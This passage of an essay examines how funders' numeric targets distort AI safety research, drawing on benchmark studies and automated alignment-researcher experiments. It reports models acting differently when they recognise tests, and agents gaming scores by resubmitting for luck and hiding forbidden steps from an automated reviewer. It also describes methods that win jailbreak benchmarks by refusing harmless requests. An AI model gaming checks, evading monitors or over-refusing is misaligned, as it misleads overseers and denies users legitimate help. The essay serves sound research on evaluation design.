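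About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. Tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge were among those that followed it closely. Tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, followed it much less. On tests of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, more capable models were less safe because they knew more.

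A funder that pays for higher scores on such a benchmark may be buying progress that would have happened anyway. Suppose the average score rises from 60 to 75 during a three-year programme, but new models would have reached 72 without the funded work. The programme can truthfully report a 15-point rise, even though it caused only 3 of those points. SunShot's officials benefited in a similar way from the worldwide fall in panel prices. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

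In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy tried to avoid this problem by asking researchers who studied misbehaviour to look for cases in which a model competently pursued a forbidden goal, and to leave out cases in which the model misunderstood the task or made a mistake. Open Philanthropy expected such mistakes to become rarer as models became more capable.

A property that improves with capability can still matter for safety. A medical model that makes fewer dosing errors will harm fewer patients, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation also does not prove that safety research contributed nothing, since training on human preferences is one reason chat models give answers people like. Ren and colleagues partly answer this objection with results for base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into chatbots. Among these models, the correlation between MT-Bench and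 capability was still 64.2 percent, and some of the best scored higher than many chat models.

A more serious weakness is that the models ranged from half a billion to more than 100 billion parameters, and almost any useful skill will improve with size across that range. The correlation could be much weaker among the leading models of a single year, which a funder would most want to compare. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation also does not prove that a benchmark is good. A benchmark with random scores, for example, would have a correlation near zero.

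The study is therefore better evidence of where a funder's money is needed than of which properties matter. If a score rises with every new generation of models, the funder needs a reason to think its grants will raise it further.

### From a test score to actual harm

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still measure harm poorly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for risks researchers already understood, usually with a fixed set of prompts. Another 33 were designed to find new examples of expected problems, and only two were designed to find problems nobody had anticipated.

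Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because it is hard to write a standard test for something nobody has thought of. Repeating tests for known problems is also useful, just as a car manufacturer keeps testing the brakes. The danger is treating a good result as evidence of general safety. Only 34 percent of the benchmarks came with a statement of which risks they left out.

Yu and colleagues also found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A pass rate doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request or how much harm an answer would do. One of their examples uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model.

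| Type of request | Share refused in the test | Requests per 100,000 real messages | Expected requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | about 1 |
| Hate or toxic language | 95.1% | 140 | about 7 |

The last column multiplies the share of requests in each category that the model did not refuse by how common that category was in a collection of real conversations. The refusal rates look similar, but the expected number of unrefused requests differs about sixfold. If a funder rewarded the average refusal rate, a one-percentage-point gain would earn the same credit in either category, although it would stop almost three times as many requests in the hateful category as in the other.

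Even this correction leaves out severity, and one answer that encourages suicide may do more harm than seven insults. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the choice of levels. A programme that set a target for refusals could meet it by concentrating on requests that are easy to recognise and do little damage.

Language model benchmarks outside safety have similar problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a funder cannot tell whether a project that beat its target by one point made a real improvement or was lucky.

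### When a model can recognise the test

A language model can sometimes respond to being tested, because the wording of a task or an artificial setting may reveal that the task is part of an evaluation. A manufacturer may design a solar panel to pass the hail test, but the panel behaves the same way in a laboratory as it would on a roof.

In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined the reasoning that models write out before they act. During one experimental training run, the share of cases in which this reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to take covert actions against their instructions.

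A hypothetical model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2 percent of the test cases in a safety benchmark, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8 percent. If it recognises 20.6 percent, the measured rate falls to 7.9 percent. The score improves by about a fifth, although the model behaves no better in real use.

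The experimental result comes from a single training run, so it does not show how quickly this awareness is growing in AI models generally. It may also be an underestimate, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning. The main worry for a funder is that, once the score becomes a target, researchers who keep whichever version of a model scores best will tend to keep versions that recognise more of the tests, even if nobody intends to cheat.

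DARPA says that capable agents can "game" existing benchmarks once they detect that they are being tested, and it wants evaluations that change over time and disrupt the agent's surroundings. Schmidt Sciences asks how to build tests that stay valid when people or models optimize against them. Both funders treat how to design such evaluations as an open research question, which is a good reason not to tie grants to a fixed safety score yet.

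Models can also raise a score by cheating on the task. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when attempts in which the model had cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. A third way of scoring them gave about 71 hours.

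Neither rule is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if the model could have completed the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Time horizon measures capability, but the same difficulty affects safety decisions that depend on capability. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol could fall above or below that threshold depending on which rule was used, even though its behaviour was the same.

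### Targets for spending and computing power

A funder that does not trust benchmark scores can instead set a target for the resources that go into safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

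In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. By then both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

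According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent of the computing power every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it near the end. Under the last interpretation, nobody could have shown in 2024 that the company had broken its promise. The pledge also covered only the computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the company could have kept its promise with 2 percent of the new total.

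Other proposals apply to whole budgets. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A company could meet this target without doing any additional safety research.

| What the company does | Reported safety spending | Reported research budget | Safety share | Additional safety research |
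|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 90 | 11% | 0 |
| Moves 20 units to new safety projects | 30 | 90 | 33% | 20 |
| Relabels 20 units of existing work as safety | 30 | 90 | 33% | 0 |
| Reclassifies 60 units of model training as production | 10 | 30 | 33% | 0 |

Relabelling need not involve an outright lie, because much of an AI company's work could reasonably go under either heading. Training a chatbot on human preferences makes it less likely to give harmful answers and also makes it a better product. An auditor could not easily separate the two purposes by looking at results, since the alignment benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked capability. Similarly, protecting a model from theft keeps dangerous technology away from criminals and also protects the company's investment.

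An important advantage of spending targets over target scores is that a guaranteed budget, like the fixed payment in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, lets researchers pursue ideas that may not improve any benchmark for years. Computing power is also much easier to measure than safety.

That advantage depends on the researchers receiving the resources. OpenAI's pledge seems to have failed at this step, before relabelling could become a problem. The company published no regular account of how much computing power the team used, so the public learned of the shortfall mainly from former employees and anonymous sources.

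## Automated researchers optimizing an alignment score

Most safety funders avoid tying research to a score, but in 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two studies of research guided entirely by one. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed methods, ran experiments and received a score for each result. Such agents can try hundreds of methods in a few days and record each attempt, so observers can watch the development of distortions that took years to appear in other fields.

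### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, took up the problem that OpenAI's superalignment team had worked on. One of the researchers, Jan Leike, had helped lead that team. In their experiment, a weak AI model stands in for human supervisors. It labels training examples, some of them incorrectly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The stronger model would repeat the weak model's mistakes if it merely copied them, but it may know enough to do better.

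The agents tried to maximize the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. With a weak teacher at 60 percent accuracy, a student at 75 percent and a ceiling of 80 percent, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75.

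The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model fees. Each agent had its own workspace, could read the others' findings on a shared forum, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score.

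The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, checking mathematics answers and computer code. They could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

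A test on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the technical account, the method tested had scored 0.78 on the chat task, not 0.97. Anthropic's own summary nevertheless describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's advantage had vanished in production. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's own preferences between replies, and they suspect that it failed. A single failed attempt is weak evidence about the other methods, but there is still no evidence that any of them improves a commercial model.

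### Shortcuts to a higher score

Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so the student could choose that answer and ignore its teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge to see whether it worked. These are sensible ways to get the right answer, but researchers can't use them to understand how to learn from a weak teacher.

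Other agents exploited the scoring system. They trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result, or worked out a few correct labels from small changes in the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task.

The researchers had worked hard to prevent shortcuts. For example, they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty, so that the agents could not use difficulty to guess the answer. Even so, they predicted none of the shortcuts the agents found, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. They used the chat task for the main experiment partly because it was harder to game than mathematics or code.

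The agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used to choose between versions of a method. Limiting submissions suppressed the shortcuts only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents chose their submissions more carefully but used the same shortcuts.

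The mathematics agents were scored partly on problems from a separate competition, but some shortcuts that exploited patterns in the data worked there too, presumably because the new problems had the same patterns. A held-out test that resembles the original test too closely can therefore miss a shortcut.

The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, since it was the best of many submissions. But the same method scored 0.94 on mathematics, which luck on the chat data cannot explain, so most of the improvement over the human baseline was probably real.

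### A stricter score for ten failures

In August, another team that included two of the same researchers tested agents on a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes per attempt to train a small open model.

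Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each benchmark was the model's improvement from training divided by the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 60 to 80 percent counted as 0.5. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these scores, which for n scores is the nth root of their product.

| Gains on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
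| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that maximized the ordinary average could score well by perfecting two easy benchmarks and neglecting a hard one, but with the geometric mean it had to improve all of them.

The model also had to keep its general abilities. This was a floor requirement, meaning that a result had to meet a minimum on a second quality before its score on the main metric counted. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and rejected any method that caused a statistically clear loss on one of them.

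They then tested the methods in two ways that the agents had not optimized for. One was a hidden benchmark for the same failure, stored where the agents could not read it. The other was Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one AI model invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. Because the researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods before the audit, the audit is the more independent test of the methods they chose.

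According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods improved behaviour in almost all the audits and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers compared each trained model with the same model before training, so these gains cannot be explained by the tendency of many safety scores to rise as AI models become more capable.

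Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent, and excluded them. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a luckier score, an attempt to exploit regressional error. In other runs, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden step so that the automated reviewer would miss it. The detector was another Claude model that read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. The true rate could be higher, and the researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

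### Where higher scores stopped helping

For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking. The audit rates behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. Prompt injection here means obeying instructions hidden in a document or other material the model is processing.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
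| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better in the audit than the one near the middle. The method near the bottom made the model worse than it was without training, even though its benchmark score was positive.

The extremal variant of Goodhart's law could explain this, but there are other possible explanations. The small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn, or the gains may have continued too slowly to detect. Chen and colleagues say that four methods for each of two failures cannot show which explanation is right.

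The evidence against relying on a single benchmark is clearer. When agents optimized only one prompt-injection benchmark, their winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 percent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. In a repeat of the experiment, three teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

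Models could also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. On one such benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had closed 80 percent of the gap, while the methods they accepted had closed 29 percent. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests.

The floor requirements prevented such extremes, but agents could still use up the margin the floors allowed. In a separate week-long run, twelve agents tried to improve ten safety qualities of a larger model at once. The highest-scoring entry reached 48 out of 100, but its model refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable entry scored 21.6 and only just passed the refusal check. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

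The floor for general ability was also fairly loose. A model generally had to lose about 11 to 13 points to fail the check, because the researchers could not reliably distinguish a smaller loss from chance with only 200 test questions. Instruction-following declined under the chosen method for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

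### How the agents' ideas narrowed

In the April study, the nine agents started with different, deliberately vague suggestions, such as using tools that examine a model's inner workings or giving some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without suggestions. Those agents soon concentrated on a few kinds of method, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They reached almost three times the human baseline but did much worse than the agents given different suggestions.

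Selecting ideas by score alone could make the narrowing worse. Wen and colleagues warn that such a search may abandon a promising direction because one training run failed for a technical reason that an agent could have found in the logs and fixed. In 1996, speech researchers had raised a similar concern about new methods.

In the August study, however, different starting points did not help. Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea for preventing jailbreaks. At first this produced more variety than giving all five the same idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the run, the attempts were only as varied as an even split among 1.3 kinds of method. Teams without any human idea finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

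The agents' methods converged for other failures too. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on published work. This may have been reasonable, since many of these problems already had a good known method and the agents had read the literature before they started. In the April study, the best direction was less obvious, which could explain why exploring several directions helped.

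A small experiment suggests that this convergence can have drawbacks that the score does not reflect. The researchers repeated the search for two failures but allowed only proposals that an AI judge considered sufficiently surprising. The winning scores matched or exceeded those of the ordinary searches. In the audit, the novel method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. The experiment had only one run for each failure, so it does not show that novelty generally helps. But a funder who looked only at the benchmark score would have had little reason to prefer the safer method for power seeking.

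### The comparison with human researchers

The agents outperformed people in the April study, but the two groups worked under different conditions. Two people had seven days to adapt older methods, while nine agents had 800 hours and could develop new ones. If the people worked eight hours a day, they put in about 112 hours between them. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues later paid their human participants, that labour would have cost about $17,000, close to the agents' total bill. The agents therefore got a much better result for similar money, but the study does not show what people could have done with 800 hours.

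In August, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people had at most eight hours per idea and could not test or revise anything, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Scoring by geometric mean also disadvantaged untested proposals, because an idea scored zero if there was one benchmark it failed to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

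Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with a human average of 20 percent. It also says the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed roughly two-thirds of the gap. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. The experiments support the search step, but nobody has yet tested whether people can improve the agents' methods.

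### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

In May, between the two studies, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a broader objection to automating this work, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe, and that generation then does the same for its successor. At each step, someone has to judge whether the new system is safe to use. They argue that this judgement could be disastrously wrong even if no agent deliberately sabotages the research.

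Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can measure alignment directly, because that would require giving a powerful AI system a chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it did. Researchers have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply about real use. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

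Optimization changes which errors remain. Suppose a set of research papers contains 100 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors but only 20 percent of the subtle ones. Ten obvious and 16 subtle errors remain. The review has removed most of the errors, but the subtle share has risen from 17 to 62 percent. If agents learn from the reviewers' approval, they will tend to stop making the errors that reviewers notice but will have no reason to stop making the others.

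A large amount of evidence may not help if it all depends on the same assumption. If ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. That chance rises to 10 percent if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false. Studies by copies of one AI model are likely to rely on the same assumptions. In most sciences, later work can correct such a mistake, but in alignment research, developers might release a dangerous system first.

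Bowkis and colleagues present an argument but do not measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-generated research. Reviewers who expect hidden errors might also trust such research less. If so, the main harm would be slower progress rather than false confidence.

The August study is a useful test of part of the argument. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues and reply that their own task is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks determine whether a method works. In an earlier version of the paper, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determined this. The later version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" and drops "reliably" from the title. The new wording is more accurate because people still had to choose benchmarks to represent each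 failure.

The gains on the hidden benchmarks and in the audits indicate that the agents learned more than the peculiarities of the visible tests. Otherwise, their methods should have failed on unseen material, as the single-benchmark methods did. For these ten failures, optimizing several different benchmarks changed behaviour in ways that carried over to new situations.

Those gains do not show that the researchers chose the right things to measure, because they deliberately picked hidden tests that covered the same mechanism as the visible ones. For deception, both sets of tests covered lying under pressure. The researchers regard lying on instruction as a separate mechanism, which a fix for lying under pressure might not affect. The audits also targeted the same mechanisms, and the auditor and judge were Claude models, like the agents, so a blind spot that Claude models share could have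 affected both the methods and the audits.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or very rare failures may have no benchmark. They did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

One of their experiments comes closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticize. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This time the agents optimized the audit score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent check. A weaker model can therefore quickly improve a stronger one's score on a chosen audit, but it is unknown whether the stronger model's safety improved as much outside that audit.

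## How a funder can set a number and limit the distortion

A funder can fix a target most easily before announcing it. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which the designers imagine how somebody could raise the metric without serving its purpose, then change the metric or attach conditions. CNA, an American research organisation best known for its work for the Navy, gives similar advice in its 2022 report on defense analysis, *Goodhart's law*. The report suggests testing a proposed measure in a war game or against a "red team" whose job is to beat it.

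The CNA report distinguishes measures of effectiveness, which record whether the desired effect occurred, from measures of performance, which only correlate with that effect. Its examples of manipulated performance measures include body counts in the Vietnam War and the readiness rates of fighter aircraft. Measures of effectiveness are harder to manipulate but harder to obtain, so a research funder often has to use an imperfect number and add safeguards.

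Safeguards cannot fix a metric that has no causal link to its purpose. In one of Manheim's examples, a school rewards attendance, and the pupils who would otherwise have stayed away come to class and sleep. Secret tests and outside auditors would show only that attendance had risen. To catch this mistake, the funder has to write down, step by step, how a higher score is supposed to produce the benefit.

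### Several metrics with floors

If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science and art do not count. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of the missing subjects reduces the pressure to drop them. A research funder can get the same effect with floors, which are minimum results required on qualities other than the main metric. A weighted total would let a team offset a terrible result on one quality with an excellent one on another, but a floor prevents this. Floors therefore counter the multitask problem, and they also limit extremal failures because a team cannot push the main metric into a range where another measured quality collapses.

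Every floor needs its own tests, and the designers must protect each added metric from gaming. The CNA report recommends measuring all the relevant characteristics of a system instead of a representative few, but a long list makes it harder for new methods to qualify. A promising prototype with a 90 percent chance of clearing each of ten independent floors has only a 35 percent chance of clearing them all. A funder can reduce the risk of rejecting such prototypes by applying the floors to final demonstrations but not to early experiments.

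Floors fail when the metrics share a weakness. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on every test. A limit can also become the level everyone aims for. In an example Manheim cites, regulators capped the working hours of airline crews, and airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. Some crews may have ended up more overworked than before. A funder should therefore set a floor at a level it would accept as the normal result.

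### Tests that grantees have not seen

A secret test counters gaming because grantees cannot tune their work to questions they have not seen. It also exposes lucky scores. Manheim adds that people must still understand the goal even though they don't know the metric, since students who don't know the subject of an exam have no reason to study for it.

A secret test becomes less secret over time, because grantees can work out what the funder measures from who gets rewarded, and officials whose own careers depend on good results may leak the test. Secret tests therefore work best when the funder uses each one only once, as schools do with exams. Writing each new test costs money, and grantees learn less from a score if they cannot see what they got wrong.

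Randomization can protect a test whose contents are public. A funder might publish five tests and announce that it will pick two at random at the end. A team that has learned to cheat on one test then has only a 40 percent chance of benefiting. But one trick may work on all five, and grantees may think the lottery unfair. If the funder randomizes the weights of different metrics, the weights will also fit the purpose less well than carefully chosen ones. A funder could also randomly assign different metrics to different teams and compare the teams to learn how each metric affected the work, which nobody could do for the solar or ignition targets.

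Neither method helps if the test measures the wrong thing. A secret test of word error rate would still have given a harmless slip the same weight as an error that reversed an instruction.

### Outside measurers and later criteria

The CNA report advises analysts to counter false and flattering reports by using data that the organisation under review did not produce. To get such data, the funder has to pay for a second laboratory, and grantees have to give it access to their work. Outside measurement fails when the outsider accepts the same assumptions as the organisation it is checking. An auditor who checked the arithmetic behind the modelled price of cellulosic ethanol would have confirmed the price, because the error lay in the assumed uptime. An outsider who depends on the funder for future contracts may also share its interest in good news.

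A funder can leave part of the judgement until the results are in. Grantees cannot easily game criteria that do not exist yet, and judges who see the finished device can notice if the metric no longer tracks its purpose. The drawbacks are late feedback and a strong suspicion of unfairness, since the judges could choose criteria that favour a team they like or justify a decision they have already made. Manheim suggests announcing the possible metrics in advance and having someone, preferably with no stake in the outcome, decide afterwards only which to drop or how to weight them.

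Judges can also use their own expertise. Programmers who rate one another's work will notice sloppy code that a count of finished tasks would reward. But Manheim warns that peer ratings take time away from the work and encourage people to curry favour.

### Review dates and reserved money

Metrics that work at first tend to go wrong as people and circumstances change, so Manheim recommends scheduled reviews. A review can catch an extremal failure or a change outside the programme, such as the sudden fall in the price of silicon panels. The funder should state in advance what evidence would make it revise or drop the target. Otherwise, outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from a retreat. The ethanol laboratory had good reasons for doubling its cost target, but an official who only wanted to declare success could have offered similar ones.

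Reviews make it harder for grantees to plan, and teams that are behind will argue for an easier target. Reviews are also worth little if they are run by the officials who announced the target. The CNA report concedes that its recommendations burden managers who already have tight budgets, and that managers may dismiss the danger because the harm comes later. It therefore advises building the checks into a process the organisation already requires, such as peer review.

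The funder can also reserve a fixed share of the budget for work that will not move the metric before the deadline. This protects work on unmeasured qualities and on methods that have to get worse before they get better. The reserve slows progress towards the target, and there is no simple way to tell work that needs more time from work that will fail. Managers will be tempted to take money from the reserve as the deadline approaches, or to relabel ordinary projects so that they qualify for it, so a separate panel should control it.

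### Evidence on looser direction

The best evidence on open-ended funding comes from the US Air Force, which ran two kinds of grant competition for small firms side by side. In conventional competitions, it asked for a specific product, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In open competitions, which began in 2018, a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

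*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) estimated how each kind of award affected the winners. Three evaluators scored every proposal, and the budget determined the score a firm needed to win. Firms just above and just below that cutoff were similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The main sample covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won such an award. The researchers followed them until early 2023.

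| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the grant programme | +11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | about +12 points | No significant effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | Negative, weakly significant |
| More small-business awards | No effect | Positive, weakly significant |

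The open winners did better even though their first awards were about $50,000, compared with $150,000 for conventional ones. The conventional awards seem mainly to have led to further conventional awards, an outcome the Defense Department wanted to avoid.

Open competitions attracted different firms, including more from places such as Silicon Valley, so differences between the firms could explain the result. To check this, Howell and colleagues studied 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before entering an open one. Winning an open award raised these firms' chance of a later defense contract by 15.1 percentage points. The researchers also found that, among conventional competitions, winners produced more patents when the call was loose enough to attract varied proposals.

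The estimates are imprecise, especially for defense contracts, and a later contract did not have to involve the technology in the original proposal. Venture capital and patents are also measures of performance, and China's experience shows that patents can track invention only loosely. Rathje worked for the Air Force, which ran the programme. More fundamentally, the competitions differed in how narrowly the Air Force described the product, and the study did not compare competitions with and without a numeric target. An open call could still set a number, for example by inviting any method that brings solar power below a dollar per watt. The study supports leaving the method open and reserving money for unexpected proposals, but it is not evidence against setting a number.

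For longer projects, the closest comparison is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its investigators change direction. The paper compared these biologists with similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants, which had shorter review cycles and called for results defined in advance. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it estimated that the institute's support raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent and of papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent.

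The institute's scientists also failed more often, publishing 35 percent more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' ages. This fits the view that they took more risks, and it would be hard to explain if the institute had merely picked rising stars. But the institute chose these scientists for their promise, and no statistical adjustment can fully account for what its judges saw in them. It also gave them more money and prestige, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the institute's patience. A funder also cannot assume that the same freedom would work as well for less accomplished scientists.

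### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

A target can distort or improve a field only as far as researchers are willing to change their work to get the funding. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated this willingness from scientists' responses to targeted NIH competitions, in which the agency typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. He inferred the cost of changing direction from which scientists applied, how much money was available and how closely the topic resembled their earlier work.

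According to Myers, scientists would expect roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides, to change the content of their research by about 30 percent. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a small change of direction required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work moved closer to the topic the agency wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. A target backed by grants of ordinary size will therefore mostly attract researchers who already work near it, and only for a while, which limits how much it can harm or help a field.

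In the published version of his study, Myers found that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. His figures come from biomedical scientists with long, specialised training. AI researchers who share software and computing methods may need less money to change subject, though he did not test this.

### A programme against attacks on AI agents

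In a hypothetical example, a funder announces a $100 million programme to cut the success rate of attacks on AI agents from 40 percent to 1 percent in four years. The agents read a user's email and web pages and act on them, and attackers hide instructions in both. The official test is a public set of 1,000 attacks, of which 400 succeed at the start.

A team could meet the target by making its agent refuse legitimate tasks. The agents initially complete 900 of 1,000 ordinary tasks. If a team makes its agent stop whenever a message contains an instruction, the attack rate might fall to 1 percent and completed tasks to 500, because ordinary email often contains instructions.

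Training on the public attacks would also work. The agent might resist 99 percent of the known attacks but fail against 35 percent of new ones. If real attackers used an even mix of both, their success rate would be 18 percent, rising towards 35 percent as they abandoned the attacks that no longer worked.

If teams can choose their own tests, they may not need to improve much. Suppose half the attacks are crude and succeed 10 percent of the time, while the other half are subtle and succeed 70 percent of the time. A team that tests only against crude attacks starts at 10 percent without doing any work. It can then reach 1 percent without making the subtle attacks any less effective, which leaves the rate on the full set at 35.5 percent.

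The funder could rewrite the programme as follows.

| | First version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | 1% of attacks succeed on a public test | 1% succeed on 1,000 new attacks each year |
| Floors | None | At least 880 of 1,000 ordinary tasks completed, and no class of attack succeeds more than 3% of the time |
| Tester | The grantees | An outside attack team that keeps its attacks secret until the test |
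| Budget | $100 million for lowering the rate | $65 million for lowering the rate, $15 million for testing and $20 million in reserve |
| Review | None | After two years, by a panel without grantees |

A larger test makes it less likely that an agent will pass by luck. An agent that gives in to 2 percent of attacks on average would have about a 40 percent chance of passing a test that allows at most one failure in 100 attacks. If the test allows at most ten failures in 1,000 attacks, the chance falls to about 1 percent. These figures assume that the attacks are independent, which is optimistic if the same few people write them all.

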